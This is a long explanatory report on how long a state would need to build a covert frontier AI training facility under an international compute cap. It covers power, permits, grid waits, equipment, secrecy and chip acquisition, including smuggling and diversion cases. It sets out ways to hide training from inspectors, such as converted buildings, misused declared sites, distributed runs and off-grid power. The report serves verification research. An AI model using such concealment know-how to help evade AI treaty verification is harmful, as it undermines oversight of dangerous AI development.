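# How long it would take to build a covert facility for training frontier AI, and how such estimates are made

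## What is being estimated, and when the clock starts and stops

A frontier training facility is a data centre in which a company or a government trains the largest AI models of its time. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, step by step, to improve its outputs. The work is far too large for one chip, so tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips share it and exchange results throughout, which requires a very fast internal network. MIRI's *Summary*, an account of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this requirement among the features that distinguish large-scale training from other uses of the same chips.

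The chips and the network fill the halls. The substation or generators that power them stand outside, along with the cooling plant, which removes the heat that nearly all of the chips' electricity becomes. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 chips uses cooling tower arrays or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building with a footprint of about 2,000 square metres.

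A covert facility is a data centre that a state or other large actor hides from other states or from inspectors, by concealing either that it exists or that it is used to train AI. Most of the evidence on how quickly training facilities are built comes from sites that companies built openly. Estimates for covert facilities therefore start with those sites' build times and add extra time for secrecy, based largely on judgement.

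### Why anyone asks

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap the size of AI training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To enforce these limits, it would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how they are used. The ceiling is low by present standards. By the draft's own estimate, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows. Other drafts are looser;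 of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a strict ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

A government that accepts such a cap will want to know how long a rival would need to secretly build what the cap prohibits. Inspectors and intelligence services would have many chances to find a project that took several years, but might have none if it took only a few months. Nuclear analysts make a related estimate called "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb.

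The answer can also determine whether an agreement is reached. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can check compliance. An article in War on the Rocks cites the nuclear test-ban talks, which produced a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification.

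*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that holds back superintelligence until 2040. The deal is explicitly designed to achieve its purpose before a covert project could set off runaway improvement in AI, which could give the project's owner a decisive advantage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the group expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to get that far.

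As of October 2026, none of this has been put into practice. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and the AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, someone who favours the plan writes that it "probably won't happen". The technical work is also at an early stage. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a two-day workshop in Berkeley, says that the field had until then lacked people meeting and agreeing on the next steps. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a later workshop, held in May, that drew over 100 researchers and engineers.

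### Sizes, and the power they need

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count capacity in a common unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, so two sites with the same H100e count can train at different speeds if one has a poorer network or less memory. A builder who assembles mixed chips from irregular sources would probably have the poorer network.

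The three reference sizes are 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million H100e. The smallest is near the limit of what open-source satellite analysis can reliably find. The middle one matches the record size in September 2024, when Colossus 1, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), reached 100,000. The largest is close to the 2026 record.

For the conversion to electricity, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give about 130 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder 10 MW for 10,000, which is somewhat lower but of the same order. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Scher and Thiergart put the gain at about 1.6 times a year. Dividing by 1.6 for each year gives these approximate needs:

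| Capacity | With H100 chips | With chips two years newer | With chips four years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 13 MW | 5 MW | 2 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 130 MW | 51 MW | 20 MW |
| 1 million H100e | 1,300 MW | 510 MW | 200 MW |

Epoch AI's figures offer a rough check on the rate at which computing per watt improves. The record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that record power has doubled every ten. Computing therefore grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so computing per watt improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The series is short and the sites contain chips of different ages, so the difference between 1.4 and 1.6 means little.

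The right-hand columns apply only to a builder who can get current chips. A builder who relies on older chips, taken from existing data centres or bought second-hand, stays near the left-hand column and needs several times as much power for the same capacity. The extra power matters a great deal at the upper end. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that power demand limits where in a country a gigawatt-scale site can be built, and that American companies favour states such as Texas for their abundant natural gas.

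The largest known sites are already near the top of the scale. In Epoch AI's table, the largest at the end of May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100e. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026 and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028. These figures are estimated from outside, and in its note *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI expects the true capacity of a record site to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate, and the true date within three months, 80% of the time.

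A frontier-scale training run uses about as much computation as the largest known runs at the time, so this growth raises the threshold while a site is being built. At Epoch AI's central growth rate, a project that began by copying the current record site and took two years to build would finish with about a tenth of the new record site's capacity. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, gives a result between a fifth and a twenty-fifth. An agreement that actually stopped large training runs would also stop the threshold from rising, so a hidden site of fixed size would stay useful for longer.

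A facility smaller than the record holder is not necessarily harmless. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI's table lists the record holder at that date at about 370,000 H100e. Dividing that capacity by the number of runs suggests that about 18,000 H100e would be enough for one such run a month.

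### Four ways to hide a training run

The hardest case is building a new site and hiding it from the start. The builder has to find land, power and contractors, and each of them leaves a new trace.

A builder can instead convert an existing industrial building. The best-known non-covert example is xAI's Colossus 1, which occupies a former Electrolux factory. BOND, an investment firm, reports from xAI's own figures that the project took 122 days from the start of work on the site to completion. The building already had walls and a roof, but xAI still had to obtain the computing hardware, and it did not need to conceal its suppliers, power demand or staff. No comparable covert project is on the public record, so how much slower the same conversion would be in secret has to be estimated.

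In a third case, the operator declares the data centre to inspectors but uses its chips in prohibited ways. Little or no construction time remains to estimate. The main question is whether the operator can deceive the monitors, so the proposed defences are different. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using cameras and, borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks on building design to rule out hidden rooms with undeclared chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that such checks need not be perfect, because a cheater who must stay unseen will consider both the likelihood of detection and its consequences.

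Finally, an actor could spread a run over many small sites. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent training algorithms could make this possible at frontier scale, without a large data centre. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of around 5,000 chips, and partly for this reason they would rather inspectors tracked chips than buildings. Baker and colleagues likewise expect whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip to remain effective where inspections struggle.

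Building time is decisive mainly for the new site and the converted building, so the estimates below cover those two. A short timeline for the declared data centre or the scattered sites would be weak evidence about how long either of those two would take.

### Three stages and a parallel track

Work on a hidden site falls into three stages. Pre-construction runs from the decision to build until crews break ground or take over an existing building. It includes choosing the site, designing the facility, securing money and power, and ordering equipment. Construction is the physical building or conversion, and it ends when the first electricity reaches computing equipment. Operation runs from that moment, through installation and testing, to the end of the first frontier-scale training run.

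Chip supply has its own timeline, since an actor can get chips before, during or after construction. The actor can buy them, make them or divert them, which means moving them out of recorded ownership or declared use into the covert facility. Large numbers of chips already move outside legal channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The smugglers were evading American export controls, not a treaty with inspectors, so the figure gives a sense of scale but doesn't forecast how many chips a covert project could get.

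Because the two tracks overlap, their durations do not add up. The finishing date depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest. If the halls take 18 months and the chips take 24, finishing the halls in nine months would not make the facility ready any sooner.

### When the clock starts and stops

Published building times often disagree because they measure different things. The 122 days for Colossus 1 are counted from the start of work on the site, so they exclude the earlier search for a building and negotiations, as well as any training that followed. According to the same account, company planners had been told to expect 24 months, but the two figures may not cover the same tasks. Epoch AI also starts its timelines for large American campuses when construction begins, and it dates each later milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to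 have reached it.

An estimate of how long a state would need from the decision to build must add all of pre-construction to such figures. If the state is assumed to have its chips already, the estimate must leave out the supply track. That assumption can be reasonable. The AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hide under a deal assumes that diversion begins a year before the deal, so the hidden stock already exists when it is signed. Outside observers cannot see the decision to build, so their clock starts with the first trace they notice, when the builder may already be well into the second stage.

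The choice of end point affects the estimate just as much. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's table shows about 130,000 H100e in September 2025, 510,000 in May 2026 and a projected 1 million in November 2026, so more than a year separates first power from full capacity. Prometheus follows a similar course, from 92,000 in October 2025 to a projected 1 million a year later. For a covert project, the amount of compute the builder needs therefore matters more than the full size of the campus. A builder who needed only 100,000 H100e could stop roughly where these two sites started, and using either site's completion date would overstate the time needed.

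Once the site reaches full capacity, the builder still needs months to complete a frontier-scale training run. The builder might break a treaty much earlier. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a site with 10,000 of them, sustaining 40% of that rate, would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues in about three days. The same site could be unable to complete a run that matches the frontier of 2026. The full span runs from the decision to build to the end of the first frontier-scale run, and estimates of shorter spans need to be converted to it before they are compared.

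## Before construction: site, design, power supply and equipment orders

Pre-construction, the stage before crews break ground, is hard to measure because companies do much of the work out of public view. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, provides the broadest comparison. It estimates how long a 100 MW AI data centre takes to get from project approval to first operation in ten countries, not including China. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. The United Kingdom took 34 months and Germany 42.

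Project approval here means that the developer holds the major permits and knows where the power will come from. The figures therefore leave out site selection and early planning but include construction and any remaining wait for power. Adding the figures to a construction time would count some months twice. The researchers often had to count from a project's announcement or the reported start of construction instead, because companies publish those dates.

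Colt, a data centre company, began operating a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. The paper's appendix uses a timeline of roughly three and a half years for a Colt project in the same city. If both figures describe the same site, about two and a half years passed between the land purchase and the start of the shorter timeline. This is probably a slow case, because India's grid is difficult to expand.

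### Site and money

Power largely determines where a training site goes. Land is only about 1% of the capital cost, and a training cluster does not have to be near its users. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, therefore proposes building the largest clusters wherever power can come online quickly.

American companies shorten the search by buying sites from specialist firms that have already done the paperwork. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting usually goes ahead at several sites at once, alongside planning and logistics. Some governments prepare sites themselves, including France, which has completed land permitting at twelve and offers four more near power stations with "almost immediate grid connection". In China the state chooses the regions. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national programme, launched in February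 2022, to build eight hubs and ten large data centre clusters and move computing to western regions with plentiful renewable energy. A project inside such a cluster still needs its own plot, substation and equipment.

A builder can start with a fraction of the total funding because chips and other computing equipment, which account for 70% to 80% of the capital cost, usually arrive last. The largest American companies pay mostly from their profits. Firms that borrow often have to secure the money in advance, and may have to renegotiate if the project is delayed. A state paying from its own budget doesn't need lenders, but a covert project would also have to hide the spending.

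A state would not necessarily build faster than these companies by spending more, because they already pay heavily for speed. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $543 million over its life, more than doubling its electricity price would. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) also counts the computing a company forgoes during longer construction as an expense.

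### Design and permits

The design depends on how much power each rack of chips draws, how the site removes the heat and where the electricity comes from. Builders save time by reusing a standard layout and opening the site in phases, which *Compute at Scale* (2023) described as common practice before the current boom. Some design work must precede equipment orders, because manufacturers build large transformers to each customer's specification. Published timelines rarely separate design from the rest of planning, so estimates of its length rely mostly on judgement.

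Permits can take days or years. Crusoe, which operates OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, applied on 11 January 2025 for permission to run ten gas turbines and received it on 22 January. Construction had begun in 2024. Air-quality permitting also took place during construction at a campus that Amazon is building for Anthropic in Indiana, where nearly 500 MW came online within 18 months. At Colossus 1, xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits.

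Other American projects face longer delays. Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in faster approvals, says that overlapping federal, state and local permits, transmission line approvals and grid connections cause years-long delays. The federal government has tried to shorten them. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) describes an executive order that opened selected federal sites to AI data centres and directed agencies to speed up permits there. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exempting data centres from some of the notices that trigger a review by the Army Corps of Engineers.

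A government that exempted its own project from permits would save the most time in places where other work cannot start until permits are approved. It would save little in Texas or Indiana, where builders already do other work while they wait. The industry operator whom Phillips-Robins and colleagues consulted considered energy procurement a greater bottleneck than permitting.

### Waiting for the grid

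To connect a large data centre, a utility first studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and then builds whatever is missing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected the waits that the International Energy Agency and local media had reported for new data centres:

| Place | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
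| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5 to 7 years |
| Kanto, Japan | more than 5 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Malaysia | under 3 years |
| United States overall | 1 to 3 years |

Waits are longest where the grid needs new lines or new power stations. A new American transmission line takes ten years on average, according to the Institute for Progress. In 2024, American power station projects larger than 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval of their connection request and another 35 months to begin commercial operation. Texas connects new projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. Its grid operator lets generators connect before all the grid upgrades are complete and cuts their output when lines would otherwise overload.

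Some applicants in the queue may never build. Industry insiders report that developers drop two-thirds of data centre power requests once they have to pay, so a long queue does not always mean that a lot of physical work remains. A government that can put its own project first avoids waiting for other applicants, but it still has to build the missing lines and substations.

Officials in the UAE can do this openly by directing state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority. China has the further advantage of a fast-growing supply. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and Anthropic reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in a single year, compared with several dozen in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. A national surplus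 doesn't guarantee a strong grid connection at any particular site, but it makes waits as long as Germany's unlikely for a project with central backing.

An existing building may not have enough power either. The Institute for Progress describes developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a data centre. They assumed that power would not be a problem, then learned that the utility would have to study its lines and loads extensively. They decided to generate their own electricity instead.

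An existing industrial connection could plausibly supply 10,000 H100e, even with older chips. At 100,000 H100e, the age of the chips matters much more. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows 150 to 200 MW for a cluster of that size. Few existing buildings are likely to have enough spare power for 1 million H100e, even with much newer chips.

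### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

A site that draws power from high-voltage lines needs transformers to lower the voltage and switchgear (breakers and switches) to cut off faulty circuits. In North America, the wait for a large transformer now averages more than two years and can reach five, compared with about one year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Skilled labour is scarce, and the only American maker of the special steel used in large transformers doesn't produce enough for the domestic market. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also list circuit breakers among the grid components that may be delaying projects.

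Gas turbines have a similar backlog. Industry analysts told the same researchers that turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer to arrive. GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, says it has sold out through 2028. The Institute for Progress had earlier cited a report that the company was sold out beyond 2030, but the company's own, later statement is better evidence. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, though their supply is tightening too.

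Most of these figures are for North American buyers, who import most of their large transformers and depend on China for many critical parts. A Chinese builder might therefore wait less, but that is an inference from where the factories are. A measured delivery time for a Chinese project would be much better evidence.

### On-site generation

Many American builders avoid the grid queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines or large gas-fueled piston engines. xAI used turbines with a combined capacity of about 460 MW at Colossus.

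To measure how much time this saves, Phillips-Robins and colleagues took the 23 American sites in Epoch AI's database as of April 2026, dropped three without start dates, and averaged the time from the start of each project to its first operational phase. The average was 13 months for sites that relied mainly on their own generation and 25 months for those that relied mainly on the grid. Some of the dates were still projections. Epoch AI can postpone its date for first operation until it sees evidence of cooling and power, so an unpowered hall should not count as finished.

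The researchers raised the figures to 18 and 30 months for their own estimates. They reasoned that queues had lengthened since the earliest projects, that the database might over-represent unusually large and fast projects, and that Colossus 1 was a poor model for other sites. Industry sources had also given them estimates of 12 to 18 months for projects with on-site power.

The gap between the two groups is 12 months both before and after the adjustment, but on-site generation may not account for all of it. Companies that install their own turbines tend to be in a hurry and to choose permissive states, so they might have been faster with grid power too.

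Generating power on site avoids the wait for a utility, but buying the equipment typically takes one to two years in the United States. Developers of about 30% of planned American data centres now expect to use on-site power, which lengthens the queue for turbines. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists delivery times for off-grid equipment among three reasons why developers build in phases. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, arrive in only three to four months but cost significantly more.

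On-site power generation works well up to several hundred megawatts. Gigawatt-scale sites are harder because few contractors have experience with systems that large. The operator also has to bring in fuel continuously and install spare capacity or batteries to keep the chips running when a generator fails.

A hidden site with its own generators would not appear in a utility's connection queue. Its builders would still have to buy turbines and fuel, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that surveillance could cover off-grid generation as well as public grids. They also note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so secret generation on a large scale may be possible. This comparison gives little indication of how quickly such a power supply could be built.

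### What state powers can remove

A government building its own facility can skip public consultation, use its own land and order a utility to cooperate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that China can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital with a unity rare in democracies. These powers should save time, but public sources offer only weak evidence of how much.

The UAE has many of these powers, but its estimated lead over favourable American locations is only two months, well within the error of the estimates. The Emirati figure also rests largely on a projection for Stargate UAE, a campus still under construction. It leaves out the effects of the war between the United States and Iran, for which the researchers tried illustrative delays of six and twelve months. Official dates also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data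 Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and satellite images of Colossus and of a data centre in Ajman, in the UAE.

The UAE's 20-month lead over Germany is more informative, although it reflects differences in grids as well as in government powers. State direction appears to save a lot of time where approvals and grid connections are normally slow, but little where companies already move quickly.

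Government orders can also move a project up the queue for equipment. The American Defense Production Act, for instance, allows the federal government to put some customers ahead of others when parts are scarce. Diverting a transformer from another project could cut a wait of years to the time needed to adapt and move it. But it would also make a covert project harder to keep secret, because the customer who loses the transformer will probably want to know why.

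Existing state sites probably save the most time. The Institute for Progress counted 74 American coal plants, totalling 35 gigawatts, that were due to retire by the end of 2029. It proposed building AI clusters at such sites because much of the electrical infrastructure is already there. Anthropic has suggested leasing defence and energy department land. Both proposals are for facilities built openly, but the time saved comes from existing power lines and substations, which a secret project could use just as well.

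The existing site also has to be secure enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how a secret American effort to build advanced AI could protect itself from foreign spies and saboteurs. Its authors warn in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of data centre sites could end up essentially stranded. If they are right, a state may have fewer usable powered sites than a map of its grid suggests.

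### What secrecy adds

A covert builder has reasons to avoid the firms that would normally deliver fastest. A data centre contains many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using suppliers' public statements and private records to find hidden sites. A builder who expects such checks may turn to intermediaries, less experienced manufacturers or state-owned factories. These would probably take longer to deliver, but no public data show how much longer.

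The nearest estimate comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which asserts that moving the relevant supply chains to the United States to keep out sabotaged components would take years. That is a much larger task, because those supply chains include chip manufacturing. Finding another source of transformers and cooling equipment should take less time, particularly in a country that already makes them.

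An unusual design can narrow the choice of suppliers further. Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Tens of thousands of firms worldwide can supply the concrete, steel and cooling work for a site on land. A seabed site would need pressure vessels, and the researchers link the ability to make these to the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay the power cable. The researchers expect the design to add a lot of cost and time, but they infer this from the engineering and do not measure the delay. They consider underground or disguised industrial sites on land more likely, and the added cost and time should be smaller for those.

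Estimates of how much time secrecy adds to staffing are conjecture. A state has to vet the engineers and contractors who will know what the building is for, and limit what everyone else knows. If it already employs enough people with clearances, it can do the vetting during site selection and add almost no time. If it has to recruit specialists in high-density power and cooling from private companies, waiting for their clearances could delay the design. Limiting what people know also makes mistakes more likely, since those who order the transformers may not know what load the halls will carry. The best evidence on the size of these delays comes from other kinds of secret programmes, and nobody has established how well it applies to data centres.

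Specialists who have modelled covert AI projects also disagree about them. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project writes that many of its team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### The shortest and longest defensible durations

The waits for power and equipment can overlap with construction. If a turbine takes two years to arrive and the building takes one year to construct, only one year of the wait needs to be counted as pre-construction. The table below assumes one year of construction, close to the 13 months that American sites with on-site power took. The equipment waits are the American figures for on-site power, large transformers and large turbines. The time allowed for choosing a site and preparing a design is a judgement, because no good measurement exists.

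| Starting position | Site and design | Equipment wait beyond a year of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State site with enough power and working electrical equipment | 3–6 months | none | 3–6 months |
| State site with too little power, using small turbines or engines | 6–12 months | 0–12 months | 6–24 months |
| New site that needs large transformers or large turbines | 6–12 months | 12–24 months | 18–36 months |

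The shortest defensible duration is therefore about three months. It requires a standard design, staff who already have clearances, and a government that approves its own project without delay. It is most plausible for a facility with 10,000 H100e, and possible for one with 100,000 H100e if the chips are recent or the site was once used for heavy industry.

At the high end, this stage would take about four years instead of three, assuming that vetting and finding discreet suppliers add a year that cannot overlap with other tasks. A seven-year wait for a grid connection would be a poor upper limit, because a state that wanted the facility badly enough would move its project to the front of the queue or generate its own power. A five-year wait for a transformer could extend the stage to five years or more, but only if the state could neither make one sooner nor take one from another project.

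Most of the difference between three months and four years comes from whether a site with enough power already exists. Using such a site saves one to two and a half years compared with a new site that needs large electrical equipment. Faster permits might save only weeks where builders already work in parallel. An outside analyst could therefore narrow the range most by finding out which state-controlled sites have spare power and working substations.

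## Obtaining the chips

A state can take chips that it or its companies already own, divert or smuggle them from elsewhere, or make them. A single smuggling network could supply a facility with 10,000 H100e. For a facility with 1 million H100e, obtaining the chips could take longer than constructing the building.

### From design to server

Several companies work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. A designer such as Nvidia or Huawei lays out the circuits. A factory, or fab, prints them onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the dies and supply them with data quickly. Packaging joins the dies and memory into one component. A server maker then mounts the finished chips in servers, often eight to each.

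Very few firms can do the difficult steps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging of frontier AI chips, with no rival at a comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Yield improves with practice at high volume, so a newcomer with few customers struggles to catch up.

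Inspectors could count new chips in these few known buildings, but chips are harder to find once they have gone to many buyers in many countries. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that TSMC very probably has a record of every AI chip it has made, with a unique identifier for each. Such a record would help inspectors work out how many chips exist without relying on American or Chinese figures. It wouldn't show where the chips are now, and it would omit chips made in Chinese fabs.

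### Chips a state already has

Taking existing chips is the quickest option because they are already made and tested. The limiting step is removing them from known data centres without leaving a shortage that inspectors would notice.

The number of chips a state can divert to a covert facility depends on how many it has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, counting fast and slow chips equally. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at that time. A facility with 10,000 H100e would take 0.5% of China's stock, one with 100,000 would take 5%, and one with 1 million would take half. A facility with 100,000 H100e would take less than 1% of the US stock.

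A country's total chip stock overstates what its government could quietly use, because the chips belong to many owners and come in many models. The CSIS paper argues that concentrated computing capacity matters more than the total. Taking 5% of China's stock from a few large companies would disrupt their work, so many employees would know that the chips were gone. No public source measures how long it takes to move and reinstall 100,000 chips in secret. One to six months seems reasonable for a government that can order the owners to cooperate, but that range is a judgement.

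### Diverted and smuggled chips

The best evidence on diversion comes from smuggling to China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, based on a combination of two calculations. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This calculation gave about 530,000 H100e.

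The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by their typical sales, which gives about 700,000. Both methods have wide ranges and draw partly on the same cases, so their agreement only modestly supports the total. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

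Investigators who rely only on shipping documents find much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth a total of about $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly, and it says the result almost certainly understates the true volume.

Recent cases differ greatly in size:

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | Approximate H100e | Status |
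|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | Prosecutors have filed charges; a co-founder pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 | American authorities are investigating; Nvidia disputes the claim |
| Earthmade Computer, California | 8,500 | up to 8,500 | Federal agents arrested the owner in October 2026 |
| B300 servers, Taiwan | 1,000 | 2,500 | Prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 |

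The Super Micro and Megaspeed quantities come from Epoch AI. The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed many of them on to China, but it explicitly places only $510 million of them there, all in April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, that would be about 29,000 H100e. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports the co-founder's plea.

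Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia said it had investigated and debunked claims that Megaspeed was smuggling chips (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*). The US Commerce Department has since blacklisted Megaspeed, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Mint's *Banned Nvidia chips surface in China despite Trump's '2–3 year' wait remark*.

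The Earthmade figure is based on a purchase order reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million in total. If each server held eight chips, each chip cost about $35,000, and the $300 million in the indictment would buy about 8,500. Some of the chips were older A100s, so the true capacity was probably lower. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the Taiwanese case, which involves 130 servers. The figure in the table was calculated by again assuming eight chips per server and counting each chip as about 2.5 H100e.

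The limiting step for smugglers is finding a supplier who will sell to an apparently legitimate buyer. The number of chips they obtained rose quickly, with Epoch AI's median estimates at 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or about 13,000 and 40,000 a month. Size and weight have not stopped them either. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Blackwell Tech Used At China Site Tied To Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, describes loan documents that place one in a Shanghai data centre, though how it got there is unknown.

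Other evidence links banned chips to particular Chinese models. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a claim by six unnamed people that DeepSeek was training its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" described in that account. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* describes a test by Unemployment Labs, whose researchers found traces of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of six Chinese models. They estimated that five training runs had needed about 12,000 Blackwells, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The traces do not show where the chips were, so the developers could have used them abroad. They may also have used other hardware for most of the training.

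A covert project might get fewer chips than these networks did. The smugglers supplied many customers, and selling controlled chips is legal inside China. A single project would need a large share of the flow, and an agreement would give both governments reasons to stop it. American authorities have already hidden location trackers in selected shipments, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), and Nvidia is developing a way to locate its newer chips. But a state can spend more than a smuggling ring and can use its intelligence services, and nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh the obstacles.

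Investigators also tend to find diverted chips late. Prosecutors say the Earthmade shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, about two years before the arrest. An arrest at that point can stop further deliveries and reveal a project, but it doesn't remove the chips the project already has.

### Domestic and hidden factories

China is the main example of a state that could make its own chips under an agreement with the United States. Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency, but that its AI companies still had limited access to large-scale computing.

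Epoch AI's figures give a rough ceiling on China's chip production. Through 2025, China acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production combined. Nvidia's H20, an imported model, accounted for about 220,000 of these. Domestic factories therefore made less than 1 million H100e, and probably much less, because the remainder includes other legal imports. The evidence on Chinese output is also weaker than the evidence on Nvidia's. For Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales takes volumes directly from outside analysts.

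Some Huawei-branded chips also depend on foreign parts. The Institute for Progress reports in *The H20 Problem* that Huawei bought more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so this stock would make about one million processors at most. Each would also need high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply before American export controls on it took effect in December 2024. Once that memory runs out, memory supply and the yield of domestic fabs are likely to limit Chinese production.

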